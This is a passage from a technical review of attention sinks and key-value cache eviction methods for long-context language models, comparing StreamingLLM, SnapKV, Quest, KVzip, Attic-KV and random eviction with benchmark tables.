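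Xiao and colleagues had already tried adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets heads attend to nothing, but their 160-million-parameter model still relied on the first tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 when the cache held only recent tokens and 18.01 when it also held the first four. The perplexity of an ordinary model of the same size rose only to 27.87 without the first tokens. The requirement that attention weights sum to 1 therefore probably only partly explains why models rely on these tokens.

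Researchers also disagree about whether a sink contributes anything useful. Some think its value is negligible. Others think it adds nearly the same vector to the output at every position and for every input, acting as a constant bias. Su and colleagues report that the sinks disappeared when a GPT-2 model was trained with an explicit bias of this kind. A third view is that the model stores information in the sink for later use. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the first and third views predict the same measurable signature.

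The first token in an ordinary language model cannot attend to anything after it, so it cannot store information about the rest of the text. *BOS Summary* (2026) let the start token attend to later tokens during prefill, which made its representation identify the prompt. The start token then drew less attention in all five settings tested, and more attention went to the prompt, which suggests that storing content in the start token weakened it as a sink.

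Sinks at later positions could store content, as could sinks in vision transformers, where every patch can attend to every other. Fesser and colleagues found both empty sinks and sinks with ordinary-sized values in the same vision model. Removing the second kind's contribution changed the model's representations substantially. But replacing a sink's value with one from a different image did much less damage than inserting an ordinary value, so most of what these sinks supplied did not depend on the image.

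Researchers have proposed several explanations for why the first token becomes a sink. Xiao and colleagues point out that every later token can attend to it, so training can easily make it a sink. Su and colleagues also give a role to rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode position by rotating queries and keys. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. In Llama-3.2-3B, this barely changed the share of heads in which the first token received more than 30 percent of the attention on average, which fell from 92 to 91 percent.

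Kiya and colleagues instead emphasize that the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value, unmixed with any other. When they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself too, the share of heads using it as a sink rose from 0.1 to 74 percent in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 4 to 15 percent in Mistral-7B. A follow-up used texts made of one repeated token, where mixing changes nothing because all the values are equal. The explanation held consistently in three of five models.

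Position matters more in GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to the input. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) swapped the first position's vector with a later position's in GPT2-XL, and the sink moved to the later position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism produces all sinks, because each component it identified in GPT-2 is missing from some other model that still has sinks. That would explain why each competing account has good evidence from particular models.

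The last dispute is over whether transformers need sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies an artificial task in which the model must output zero everywhere except at a trigger token. It proves that softmax attention needs a sink to do this, and constructs a solution without one for a form of attention whose weights can all be zero. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) disputes that sinks are the only way to switch a head off. If the head's output does not have to be exactly zero, each token can attend mainly to itself, a pattern the paper finds to be common in trained transformers.

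Newer designs make the first token less important. Su and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use gated attention. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, which add one learned number per head to the softmax calculation so a head can ignore every token. The collapse that Xiao and colleagues measured in Llama-2 may be much milder in such models, but their experiment with a modified softmax denominator is a reason to test this before relying on it.

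### Stable perplexity after the text has gone

StreamingLLM kept perplexity stable over 4 million tokens of books in all four model families that Xiao and colleagues tested. This does not show that the models were following all 4 million tokens, because a cache of 2,048 tokens, the size used for Llama-2, holds only about one token in 2,000 by the end of such a run.

Xiao and colleagues checked what happens to the rest with a test called StreamEval. The model reads a stream of 23-token lines and must answer a question about an earlier line every ten lines. The table shows percent accuracy for a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long texts, by cache size and the distance between question and answer. The cache always includes the first four tokens.

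| Distance in tokens | Cache 2,048 | Cache 4,096 | Cache 8,192 | Cache 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.80 | 84.60 | 81.15 | 77.65 |
| 1,840 | 75.30 | 77.15 | 76.40 | 73.80 |
| 2,300 | 0.00 | 61.60 | 50.10 | 40.50 |
| 4,600 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 62.75 | 46.90 |
| 9,200 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 45.70 |
| 18,400 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy is zero whenever the answer lies further back than the cache reaches. Later entries could in principle have preserved the answer, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiments with deleted passages. Here they preserved nothing usable, perhaps because the stream gave no sign that some lines were more worth copying than others. The table also shows that the model doesn't always use the entries it keeps. With the largest cache, it answered fewer than half of the questions at 9,200 tokens, although the answers were still in the cache.

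Perplexity does not reveal this failure because it averages over all tokens, and recent text is enough to predict most of them. If one token in 1,000 depends on distant text, and losing that text makes the correct token about 150 times less likely, the average loss rises by only 0.005 nats, which raises a perplexity of 5.40 to 5.43. Xiao and colleagues measured a similarly weak effect of cache size in Llama-2-7B. Enlarging the cache from 512 to 2,048 tokens lowered perplexity only from 9.73 to 9.08, and enlarging it to 4,096 raised it to 9.59.

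The question-answering experiment by Xiao and colleagues also doesn't test whether the model can use distant text, because it joins thousands of unrelated science questions into one stream. On the easier set, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 71.34 percent correctly with StreamingLLM, about the same as the 71.25 percent it scored when it saw each question with no earlier text. With a plain window, it scored 3.58 percent. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not extend a model's memory and is unsuitable for questions about long documents.

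Other researchers have found the same weakness in perplexity. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, which can handle only 4,096 tokens, reaches perplexities comparable to models built for long texts. *Giraffe* (2023) found that perplexity rises sharply when a text is too long for a model to process at all. When a model gradually gets worse at using its context, however, perplexity is less sensitive to the decline than retrieval tasks are.

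Perplexity can still be informative in narrower comparisons. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment that extended Llama-2-7B by several methods. The resulting models' perplexities on government reports correlated significantly with their scores on long-context tasks, including needle tests. The survey also describes LongPPL, which measures perplexity only on tokens whose prediction depends on the long context. LongPPL correlates robustly with performance on long-context tasks, which suggests that the main defect of ordinary perplexity is that it averages in many easy tokens.

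## Selection by the question: SnapKV, Quest and compression before the question is known

StreamingLLM keeps entries by position, and H2O keeps those that have received the most attention so far. Neither gives the user's question a special role. In many prompts the question comes last, after a long document, so by the end of prefill the model has computed queries for the question's tokens. *SnapKV* (2024) proposed using those queries to choose which document entries to keep. *Quest* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) kept every entry and chose which ones to read at each step.

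Both methods work well with a small share of the cache, but they choose that share for one question or for one step of an answer. Many systems prepare a document's cache once and reuse it for later questions. If the cache is compressed before those questions are known, performance can fall steeply, even with the same budget.

### How SnapKV scores the prompt

SnapKV evicts once, between prefill and decoding. It treats the last stretch of the prompt as an observation window. In each head, it adds up the attention weights that the window's tokens give to each earlier token j:

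cⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ, for every token i in the window

Every earlier token receives attention from the same number of queries, so this sum, unlike H2O's running total, is not biased towards early tokens.

SnapKV then pools the sums, replacing each one with a value computed from the token and its neighbours. *SnapStream* (2025) describes this value as an average. With an average over three tokens, a token whose own sum is 0.03 scores 0.21 if its neighbours have sums of 0.60 and 0, while an isolated token with a sum of 0.12 scores only 0.04. For each head, SnapKV keeps the tokens with the highest pooled scores and the whole observation window, and deletes everything else. During decoding, the model computes attention only over this compressed cache (*A3C3*, 2026). Versions for long reasoning repeat the eviction as the answer grows, and can then lose parts of the prompt.

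According to *SnapStream*, pooling keeps clusters of related tokens together and helps especially in needle tests. One likely reason is that when a question is about a vault's access code, the model attends to the words "access code" in the document, but the digits come a few tokens later.

SnapKV assumes that the tokens that receive attention from the window will keep receiving it throughout the answer. *SnapKV* reports consistent patterns of this kind. The assumption seems to hold for simple retrieval if the window contains the question. Shi and Gu planted a passkey in the text and tested a version of SnapKV that also evicts during decoding. Llama-3.2-1B found the passkey in 83 percent of cases with 32 entries per head and in 99 percent with 128, which matched the full cache. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed more entries, finding the passkey in 2 percent of cases with 32, 68 percent with 128 and 90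 percent with 256, compared with 96 percent with the full cache.

Pooling and adding up several queries also seem to make SnapKV more reliable than TOVA, which ranks entries by the latest query alone. With a budget of 128 entries, the Llama model found only 10 percent of the passkeys under TOVA, and the Qwen2.5 model found 12 percent. The difference was much smaller in three Qwen3 models, where TOVA stayed within 12 percentage points of SnapKV at budgets up to 64 entries.

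SnapKV's results on LongBench look less impressive at small budgets. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, whose full-cache averages lie between 45 and 50. The averages fell by 1.7 to 2.4 points with half of the cache evicted, and by 12.1 to 12.5 points with nine-tenths evicted. These experiments used KVPress, an NVIDIA software library that by default compresses the document before adding the question. The observation window therefore probably held the end of the document, so the question could not affect which tokens SnapKV kept.

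### How Quest chooses pages

Tang and colleagues observed that a token's importance depends strongly on the current query. Quest therefore keeps every cache entry and selects which ones to use at each step. Comparing the query with every key would take much of the time the method is meant to save, so Quest groups consecutive entries into pages and estimates how relevant each page could be.

For each page, it stores the smallest value, m_c, and the largest value, M_c, that component c takes among the page's keys. Component c of any key on the page lies between these two values, so for a query q and any key k on the page

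q·k ≤ Σ_c max(q_c m_c, q_c M_c)

The right-hand side is an upper bound on how well any key on the page can match the query. An entry's attention weight grows with q·k, so a page with a low bound cannot contain an entry that receives much attention. Quest computes the bound for every page, loads the pages with the highest bounds and runs ordinary attention over their entries. For a page of 16 entries, computing the bound requires two stored vectors instead of 16 keys.

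Suppose a page has two keys, (3, 2) and (1, −1), and the query is (2, −1). The smallest components are (1, −1) and the largest are (3, 2), so the bound is 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 7. The actual dot products are 4 and 3. The bound is too high because it combines the first component of one key with the second component of the other. Quest can load this page ahead of one that has a better-matching key but a bound below 7.

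Tang and colleagues reported that Quest made attention up to 7.03 times as fast and reduced the model's overall latency by a factor of 2.23, with negligible loss of accuracy on tasks with long dependencies.

Access to the current query gives Quest an advantage even at very small budgets. Shi and Gu found that, with 8 entries per head, Quest's next-token loss was 0.15 to 1.01 nats above the loss from reading the entries with the largest weights. The excess was larger for SnapKV, H2O and StreamingLLM. The test used much smaller pages than Quest was designed for, so it is weak evidence of how Quest performs in normal use.

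### From one step to a whole answer

Heads that read the same small share of their entries at each step can read very different shares over a whole answer. Suppose a head has 10,000 entries and reads 500 of them, or 5 percent, at each step. The table gives the share it has read at least once.

| Which entries the head reads | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 500 at every step | 5% | 5% | 5% |
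| The same 400, plus 100 chosen at random from the rest | 5% | 14% | 66% |
| 500 chosen at random | 5% | 40% | 99% |

An answer of 100 tokens is about a paragraph long. Measuring one step at a time would give the same figure, 5 percent, for all three heads. But permanently evicting 95 percent of the entries would do no harm to the first head, while it would remove most of the entries the other two use later.

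The middle row may be the closest to real attention, which is neither fixed nor random, since Liao and colleagues found that the most-attended tokens of successive windows only partly match. The share of entries read is an upper limit on the share that affects the answer, because a loaded page may contain many entries with negligible attention weights.

If each of ten questions about a manual requires a different 2 percent of it, a model whose cache keeps only the part required for one question will answer that question and fail the other nine. *SCBench* (2024) tested eight models on 12 tasks that reuse one cache for several turns or requests about a shared context. Methods whose memory grows in proportion to the text did well across several requests. Methods that store less did well with a single question but struggled with more complex interactions. The methods varied widely and included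 models that replace attention with a fixed-size memory, so the finding is not specific to eviction.

*KVzip* (2025) reports a similar result for eviction alone. When one compressed cache had to serve many questions, performance dropped even when existing eviction methods removed only 10 percent of the entries.

### The same eviction before and after the question

Shi and Gu were trying to explain an earlier result when they measured the effect of seeing the question. They had built an eviction rule that, like SnapKV, ranks entries by attention from an observation window, but lets different layers keep different numbers of entries. With a budget of 128 entries per head, three of four models retrieved 37 to 100 percent of planted needles under this rule, compared with 0 to 11 percent under SnapKV. The flexible budgets seemed to explain the improvement.

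However, the two methods evicted entries at different times. Shi and Gu's rule ran after the model had processed both the document and the question, so its observation window included the question. SnapKV ran in KVPress, which compressed the document before the model processed the question. Shi and Gu therefore repeated eight of their runs on Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 or 128 entries per head, and moved the eviction to the end of the document. Retrieval accuracy fell by 87.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 86.3 to 89.0), so almost all of their rule's advantage had come from including the question in the observation window.

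Evicting after the question could help in two ways. The question's queries can improve the ranking of entries, and the question's tokens can attend to the whole document before eviction and store some of its content in their own entries. To separate these effects, Shi and Gu evicted after the question but ranked entries using only the queries of document tokens. Accuracy fell by 88.2 points, about the same as before. Letting the question's tokens attend to the full document had therefore not preserved the answer in a usable form, although in other experiments, such as Li and colleagues' deleted passages, later entries did carry content from earlier ones. This eviction also removed four to six of the question's 39 tokens, but Shi and Gu consider that far too few to explain the fall.

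Memory use does not explain the fall either. The runs that evicted at the end of the document used 1.43 times as much memory as runs with SnapKV's timing, but scored only 2.6 points higher.

These results show that 64 or 128 entries per head can be enough for Llama-3.1-8B to find a needle, but that attention at the end of the document barely indicates which entries those are. A high score under question-aware eviction is therefore evidence only about what one question requires.

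### KVzip: scoring entries by repeating the text

A system that prepares caches before the question is known needs a substitute for the question, and KVzip uses the document itself. After prefill, with all entries still in the cache, KVzip gives the model the instruction "Repeat the previous context:" followed by the same text. The model does not have to generate the copy, because it is already in the input. As the model processes the copy, its heads attend back to the stored entries that help predict each next token.

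Each entry's score is the largest attention weight it receives during the repetition:

sᵢ = max aₜᵢ, over every repeated token t and every query head that shares the entry

As in Feng and colleagues' method, taking the maximum protects entries that matter to only one query. KVzip then keeps the highest-scoring entries across all layers and heads. The reasoning is that a cache good enough to reproduce the whole document should be good enough for any question about it.

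Repeating the text also lets queries attend to more of the document than they could during prefill, because a query in the repetition can attend to every stored key (*EchoPress*, 2026). For long documents, KVzip repeats the text in chunks.

*KVzip* reports that its method can remove up to 70 percent of the cache with negligible loss in tests where one cache serves many questions. However, common test software masks the evicted entries instead of freeing their memory. *EchoPress* measured KVzip's overhead at 2.1 to 2.2 times the ordinary prefill time, and Shi and Gu measured 8.7 to 13.6 times in their own implementation. SnapKV's whole procedure, including prefill, took only 1.03 to 1.13 times as long as prefill alone.

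### Why repeating everything fails at small budgets

KVzip treats every part of a document as equally worth repeating. This hardly matters at a budget of 30 percent, but Shi (2026), in *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing*, found that it matters a great deal at 5 percent. Shi tested KVzip+, a version that also accounts for how much each entry's value contributes to the head's output. On RULER with texts of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 96.5 with the full cache, 58.6 with KVzip+ at a 5 percent budget and 31.5 at 3 percent.

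Shi counted how many of the answer's cache entries were kept, over all layers and heads. A method that treats all tokens alike would keep 5 percent of them. On seven of eight needle tasks, KVzip+ kept 5.7 to 7.1 percent. A model repeating ordinary prose attends to nearly every part of it, so the answer received hardly more of the budget than the surrounding text did. The eighth task fits this explanation because its filler is one repeated sentence, which the model can predict without attending to earlier text, and KVzip+ kept 50.1 percent of the answer's entries there.

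These shares do not directly predict scores. On one needle task, KVzip+ scored 44.4 at the 5 percent budget, so either some of the few surviving entries were useful or the model found the answer elsewhere in the cache.

Shi next asked whether 5 percent of the cache was too little. The model re-read different texts before eviction, while the budget and the basic attention score stayed the same. The table shows the averages over RULER's 13 tasks on a separate set of questions. The full cache scored 94.7 on these questions.

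| Text the model re-reads | Score with 5 percent of the cache |
|---|---|
| The question and its correct answer | 93.5 |
| The question alone | 47.0 |
| The whole document | 37.8 |

A set of entries that preserves almost the full score therefore exists for each question, but finding it this way requires knowing the answer. Shi's explanation for the low score with the question alone is that the model attends to the words the question names while reading it, and attends to the answer in the document only while producing that answer. This agrees with Bilal and colleagues' finding that selecting entries with queries from a trial continuation works better than using queries from the end of the prompt. It may also explain why SnapKV needs to keep neighbouring tokens, since attention from a question often lands near the answer rather than on it.

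### Re-reading less: KV² and Attic-KV

If re-reading spreads the budget over everything the model re-reads, re-reading less is one remedy. In *KV²*, Wesch, Liu and Niehues (2026) first find informative tokens with a score that takes little compute, then have the model re-read only those. At a 2 percent budget on RULER texts of about 16,000 tokens, they report an average more than 40 points above the next-best method.

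Shi's method, Attic-KV, also selects tokens for re-reading by how much their keys differ from the document's average key. Unlike KV², it decides how much to re-read for each document. It counts the tokens in sentences that contain at least one of the most unusual keys, so the amount is large for a list of facts and small for a story with a single important detail. On a set of test documents, it ranged from 11 to 100 percent of the text and averaged 34 percent. Re-reading this adaptive amount scored 78.0, compared with 74.6 for re-reading a fixed 35 percent of every document.

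Attic-KV also has the model write six questions a reader is likely to ask and answer them by quoting the document. The model re-reads these questions and answers too, and each entry keeps the highest score it received from either text. The table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B when all of them, including SnapKV, had to evict before the question arrived.

| Method | Text the model re-reads | RULER, 5% budget | RULER, 3% budget | LongBench, 5% budget |
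|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | None | 96.5 | 96.5 | 47.1 |
| SnapKV | None | 14.9 | 8.9 | 32.2 |
| KVzip+ | The whole document | 58.6 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| KV² | A fixed share | 76.8 | 67.0 | 38.6 |
| Attic-KV | An adaptive share, questions and answers | 82.1 | 73.4 | 40.6 |

On five needle tasks where Attic-KV scored between 94 and 100, it kept 15 to 17 percent of the answer's entries, about three times as many as expected by chance. The model still found the answer with more than four-fifths of its entries removed.

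The questions and answers account for only a small part of the gain, although Shi compares the method to a student who learns more from self-testing than from re-reading. Adding them raised the RULER score at a 5 percent budget from 58.6 to 65.8 for KVzip+ and from 76.8 to 78.1 for KV². Without them, KV² still scores 18.2 points above KVzip+, so most of the improvement comes from no longer re-reading the whole document.

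The differences also shrink as the budget grows. At 10 percent, KVzip+ scored 93.0 and Attic-KV 94.1, and at 20 and 30 percent every method that Shi compared in this range came within 0.7 points of the full cache. This is consistent with KVzip's claim that a system can discard 70 percent of the cache with almost no loss.

At 5 percent, Attic-KV did not solve every retrieval task either. In two RULER tasks, the text consists almost entirely of similar pairs of names and values, and the question may ask for any of them. Attic-KV kept the answer's entries there only at the chance rate. No pair stands out, so a method that does not know the question has little basis for choosing which pairs to keep.

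Asking many questions about each document is a more realistic test. Shi compressed each of 105 long documents once and then asked all the questions about it, 1,951 in total. On ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, the full cache scored 65.7, KVzip+ 28.1, KV² 34.3 and Attic-KV 36.2. Attic-KV, the best of the three compression methods, kept about 55 percent of the full cache's score, compared with 85 percent on RULER with the same budget. RULER's needles stand out from the unrelated text around them, so a method that selects unusual keys may find them more easily than ordinary facts in an article.

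Shi also tested TaskPress, which uses a written description of the task in place of a question. It scored 34.0 on RULER at the 5 percent budget, far above SnapKV's 14.9 but well below the scores of the methods that re-read selected parts of the document.

### A case where visible questions lower the score

*Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2026) seems to show that seeing the questions can do harm. In its question-agnostic setting, the model received a passage and the software compressed the cache before the question arrived. In its question-aware setting, the prompt listed the possible questions before the passage. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale up to 100.

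| Task | Llama-3 8B, agnostic | Llama-3 8B, aware | Qwen-2.5 7B, agnostic | Qwen-2.5 7B, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about one subject | 70.05 | 69.86 | 68.80 | 69.63 |
| Short biographies | 91.28 | 92.09 | 92.20 | 90.93 |
| Repeated mentions of a subject | 79.64 | 77.66 | 73.63 | 71.88 |
| Several linked subjects | 80.33 | 81.93 | 77.46 | 79.38 |
| Coreference | 75.63 | 60.90 | 78.89 | 52.00 |

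The coreference task asks about a person in a passage of about 44 words. Some questions use the wrong pronoun, such as "she" for a man, and the correct answer to these is "I don't know". On this task, listing the questions lowered Qwen-2.5 7B's score by 26.89 points and Llama-3 8B's by 14.73. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues attribute the drop to pruning guided by the questions, which they think makes the models commit to an answer too early.

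Eviction cannot have caused these differences, because the table gives scores at 0 percent compression, where the models still had every entry. The comparison isolates the effect of listing the questions in the prompt. Plausibly, a list of possible questions suggests that each has an answer, so the models say "I don't know" less often. On the other tasks in the table, scores in the two settings differ by no more than 2 points, so the problem may be specific to questions that the model should decline to answer.

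Measuring the effect of eviction would require comparing each setting with its own full-cache score. Even that comparison would differ from Shi and Gu's test, because when the questions come before the passage, the passage's tokens can attend to them during prefill, which changes the passage's keys and values. The two settings therefore give the method different entries to choose from. In Shi and Gu's runs, the question came after the document and could not alter the document's entries, so those runs measured how well the method chose among the same entries.

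## Random eviction: how much the choice of tokens matters once the prompt is kept

Most of the methods described so far rank entries by a score, and researchers usually test a new score against older ones. These comparisons show which score is better, but not how much ranking itself helps. To measure that, Wang and colleagues built a method that keeps all the prompt's entries and deletes other entries at random. On long reasoning problems, it did about as well as the best score-based method they tested.

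### How random eviction works

The experiments used reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace of thousands of tokens before they answer. The prompts are short, so most of the cache holds text that the model wrote. Eviction therefore happens during decoding, after every 64 new tokens. Each key-value head keeps the prompt and the 64 latest tokens. It gives every other entry a random number, drawn independently of the other heads, and deletes the entries with the lowest numbers until it is back within its budget.

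Random eviction keeps more of the recent text, and older text thins out gradually. Each draw is equally likely to remove an old entry or a new one, but an old entry has been through more draws. With a budget of 1,024 entries, an entry survives one eviction with a probability of about 0.94, and n evictions with a probability of about 0.94ⁿ. About half of the entries in the cache at a given time are gone after 11 more evictions, or about 700 tokens.

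### Results on six reasoning tasks

Wang and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models, with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion. The six tasks were MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), the 2025 and 2026 editions of the mathematics competition AIME (30 problems each), HMMT, another competition (60 problems), and LiveCodeBench (383 programming problems). The budgets were about a quarter of a typical trace, or a third for LiveCodeBench. The models attempted each problem 2 to 16 times, with the most attempts in the competitions, where there are few problems and results vary more.

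The comparison included four methods that score tokens. SnapKV was applied repeatedly during decoding. R-KV combines SnapKV's score with a penalty for keys that resemble others in the cache. VaSE reserves some cache slots for entries whose value vectors span the widest range of numbers, and fills the rest by random sampling weighted by attention. TriAttention uses statistics collected in advance about a head's queries to predict how much attention each key will receive later. The table gives percent accuracy for Qwen3-4B, with the two AIME editions combined.

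| Method | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | AIME | HMMT | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget per head | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| Full cache | 93.9 | 56.2 | 64.2 | 46.2 | 80.7 |
| Random eviction | 87.4 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 43.8 | 74.4 |
| TriAttention | 86.4 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 43.7 | 75.5 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 46.1 | 59.6 | 42.1 | 70.0 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 37.1 | 71.2 |
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 39.5 | 50.7 |

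The main results include 60 comparisons between random eviction and a scored method, across Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning. Random eviction did significantly better in 31 and significantly worse in one. The tests paired the methods' results by problem, and a difference counted as significant only if it passed both a bootstrap test, which resamples the problems, and a sign test. In 20 additional comparisons on Qwen3-14B, random eviction did significantly worse in three.

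TriAttention was the strongest competitor. In 20 comparisons with random eviction across the four models, it averaged a difference of 0.0 points, ranging from 2.8 points behind to 2.9 ahead. Wang and colleagues note that they did not formally test for equivalence, so their claim of a tie rests on these differences.

### Giving every method the prompt

We can learn little about scores from the 31 wins, because most of them came from comparisons with methods that had deleted part of the question. TriAttention keeps the whole prompt, as random eviction does. SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE reserve places only for the attention sinks at the start, so the rest of the prompt competes with the trace for the remaining places. In logs from four combinations of model and task, SnapKV kept only 32 to 42 percent of the prompt's tokens in at least one head, and R-KV kept 55 to 91 percent.

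Wang and colleagues therefore barred every method from evicting the prompt. They also tested random eviction without this rule, and a recency window, which keeps only the latest tokens, with and without the rule. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on MATH500, where the full cache scores 93.9.

| Method | Without the rule | Prompt kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random eviction | 45.9 | 87.4 | 41.5 |
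| Recency window | 24.6 | 84.3 | 59.7 |
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 | 12.6 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 | 0.2 |

Keeping the prompt matters far more here than which of the remaining entries are kept. When every method must keep the prompt, the gap between the best and worst falls from 56 points to 6. Methods that had been losing more also gained more. On GPQA-Diamond, requiring the prompt to be kept raised Phi-4-reasoning's score by 22.5 points with SnapKV, 10.2 with VaSE and 1.9 with R-KV.

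The largest gains may come partly from restoring the attention sinks rather than from keeping the question. Neither the plain recency window nor unprotected random eviction reserves space for the sinks, and the rule restores them. SnapKV gives a cleaner comparison because it already kept the sinks, so its gain of 12.6 points must come from the rest of the prompt.

With the prompt kept, SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE did slightly worse than the recency window on this task, and 4 to 6 points worse than random eviction. Across all the settings where Wang and colleagues kept the prompt for these three methods, none of the 27 results beat random eviction, possibly because the methods concentrate the budget on a few high-scoring tokens. In a typical head, random eviction still held 19 percent of the tokens written 1,000 to 2,000 tokens earlier, compared with 14.5 percent for SnapKV, 10.5 for R-KV and 8.6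 for VaSE. This can't be the whole explanation, since TriAttention held only 12.7 percent and still matched random eviction.

### Why the remaining loss matters

A tie between random eviction and TriAttention is evidence about how well TriAttention scores tokens, but it does not show that the evicted tokens were unused. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B scored 6.5 points lower with random eviction than with the full cache, and 7.5 points lower with TriAttention. Random eviction roughly doubled its error rate, from 6.1 to 12.6 percent. Both methods probably deleted tokens the model would have used, perhaps on different problems. The loss from random eviction was 8.0 points for Qwen3-32B on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.2 points for Phi-4-reasoning on MATH500.

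Accuracy may also understate what the models lost, because they wrote more when entries were missing. Qwen3-4B's solutions to MATH500 problems averaged 5,300 tokens with the full cache and 7,100 with random eviction. On LiveCodeBench, the average for Qwen3-32B rose from 10,300 to 18,400. A model that has lost an intermediate result can sometimes derive it again and still reach the right answer, in which case keeping the deleted entries would have saved it the extra work. The averages are only suggestive, since they also include attempts that repeated themselves until they reached the 32,768-token limit.

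### Restatement in reasoning traces

The model does better than might be expected after randomly losing three-quarters of its working. Wang and colleagues attribute this to restatement, meaning that reasoning models tend to repeat information that later steps need. For example, a model may work out that a side is 12 cm long, write "since the side is 12" a few lines later, and mention the 12 again in the last step. The R-KV paper had already documented such repetition.

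Each restatement creates new entries, which have faced few evictions. A token written about 1,900 tokens ago has been through some 30 evictions, and the formula above gives a chance of about 16 percent that a given head still holds it. If the model repeated it 320 tokens ago, the repetition has been through only 5 evictions, and the chance that the head still holds it is about 73 percent. The original can therefore be evicted while the number remains in the cache through its repetition.

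Wang and colleagues also tested a more destructive form of eviction, a shared draw that keeps the same random positions in every head. When heads draw separately, a token is completely lost only if every head deletes it. Of the tokens written 1,000 to 2,000 tokens earlier, 78 percent had survived in at least one head under separate draws, but only 16 percent under the shared draw. Accuracy on MATH500 hardly changed. With a budget of 1,024, Qwen3-4B scored 87.1 with the shared draw and 87.4 with separate draws. With a budget of 512, it scored 78.8 and 78.9.

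In many eviction results, a token deleted in most heads may remain readable in a few. Under the shared draw, however, most of the older working was gone from every head, and the model did just as well as when most of it survived in at least one. With the recency window, which kept only the prompt and roughly the last 1,000 tokens, the model still solved 84.3 percent of the problems. For most MATH500 problems, then, the model could finish without the older parts of its working, although it had needed them to write the newer parts. These results do not show whether a model with a full cache reads the original statement, the repetition or both.

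Wang and colleagues infer restatement from the contrast between good benchmark scores and a separate test in which random eviction always lost a passcode that the text stated only once. They did not count how often the traces repeat a value before using it. Later entries could also carry content from evicted ones, which would protect a result even if the model never wrote it again. The lost passcode suggests that this protection is weak, at least for a detail that the model is not working with. The researchers tried the shared draw only on MATH500 with Qwen3-4B. In a different experiment with planted facts, the number of heads that kept a copy did matter.

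### Earlier tests in which simple rules failed

Earlier work had suggested that scores matter a lot in reasoning. In *Hold Onto That Thought*, Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) compared eviction methods on eight reasoning benchmarks with budgets of 128 to 512 entries. They tested four reasoning models and one ordinary chat model, and capped each answer at 2,048 tokens. The table shows the percent accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. With the full cache, the model scored 70. KNorm keeps the entries with the shortest key vectors.

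| Method | 128 entries | 512 entries |
|---|---|---|
| SnapKV, adapted for decoding | 72 | 72 |
| H2O | 37 | 61 |
| StreamingLLM | 6 | 56 |
| R-KV | 5 | 17 |
| KNorm | 0 | 28 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that accumulated attention is the best guide to which tokens a reasoning model needs. Wang and colleagues dispute such conclusions, arguing that random baselines in earlier studies did badly because they did not keep the prompt. They cite Liu and colleagues' study as an example, but it did not include random eviction. The closest it came to a baseline that doesn't score tokens was StreamingLLM.

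The explanation fits StreamingLLM well. With 128 entries, it keeps the four attention sinks and only the 124 most recent tokens, so the question drops out of the cache soon after the model starts to write. The sinks remain, so losing them cannot be the cause. The chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, does not write long reasoning traces, so the question should stay in the window for more of the answer. With 512 entries, StreamingLLM scored 87 on this model, compared with 88 for the full cache. But the two models differ in other ways too, and Liu and colleagues did not run StreamingLLM with the prompt kept, so Wang and colleagues' result for the recency window, which rose from 24.6 to 84.3, is more direct evidence.

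Liu and colleagues' measurements give little support to their explanation that attention scores preserve critical tokens, such as the names and quantities in a problem. With 128 cache entries, the adapted SnapKV and KNorm retained the same share of critical tokens, 68.11 percent, but SnapKV solved 72 percent of the problems and KNorm solved none. The measure is also hard to interpret, because even the full cache, which deletes nothing, reached only 75.59 percent.

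The two studies also differ on SnapKV, which was the best method in one and the worst in the other. They used different versions of it, different models and very different limits on answer length, so perhaps neither ranking holds in general.

### Protecting the ends of a document

Garcia (2026), in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, found that protection also mattered more than scoring when models answered questions about documents. The document is part of the prompt in these tasks, so keeping the whole prompt would leave almost nothing to evict. Garcia instead reserved a tenth of the budget for the first tokens in the cache and another tenth for the last.

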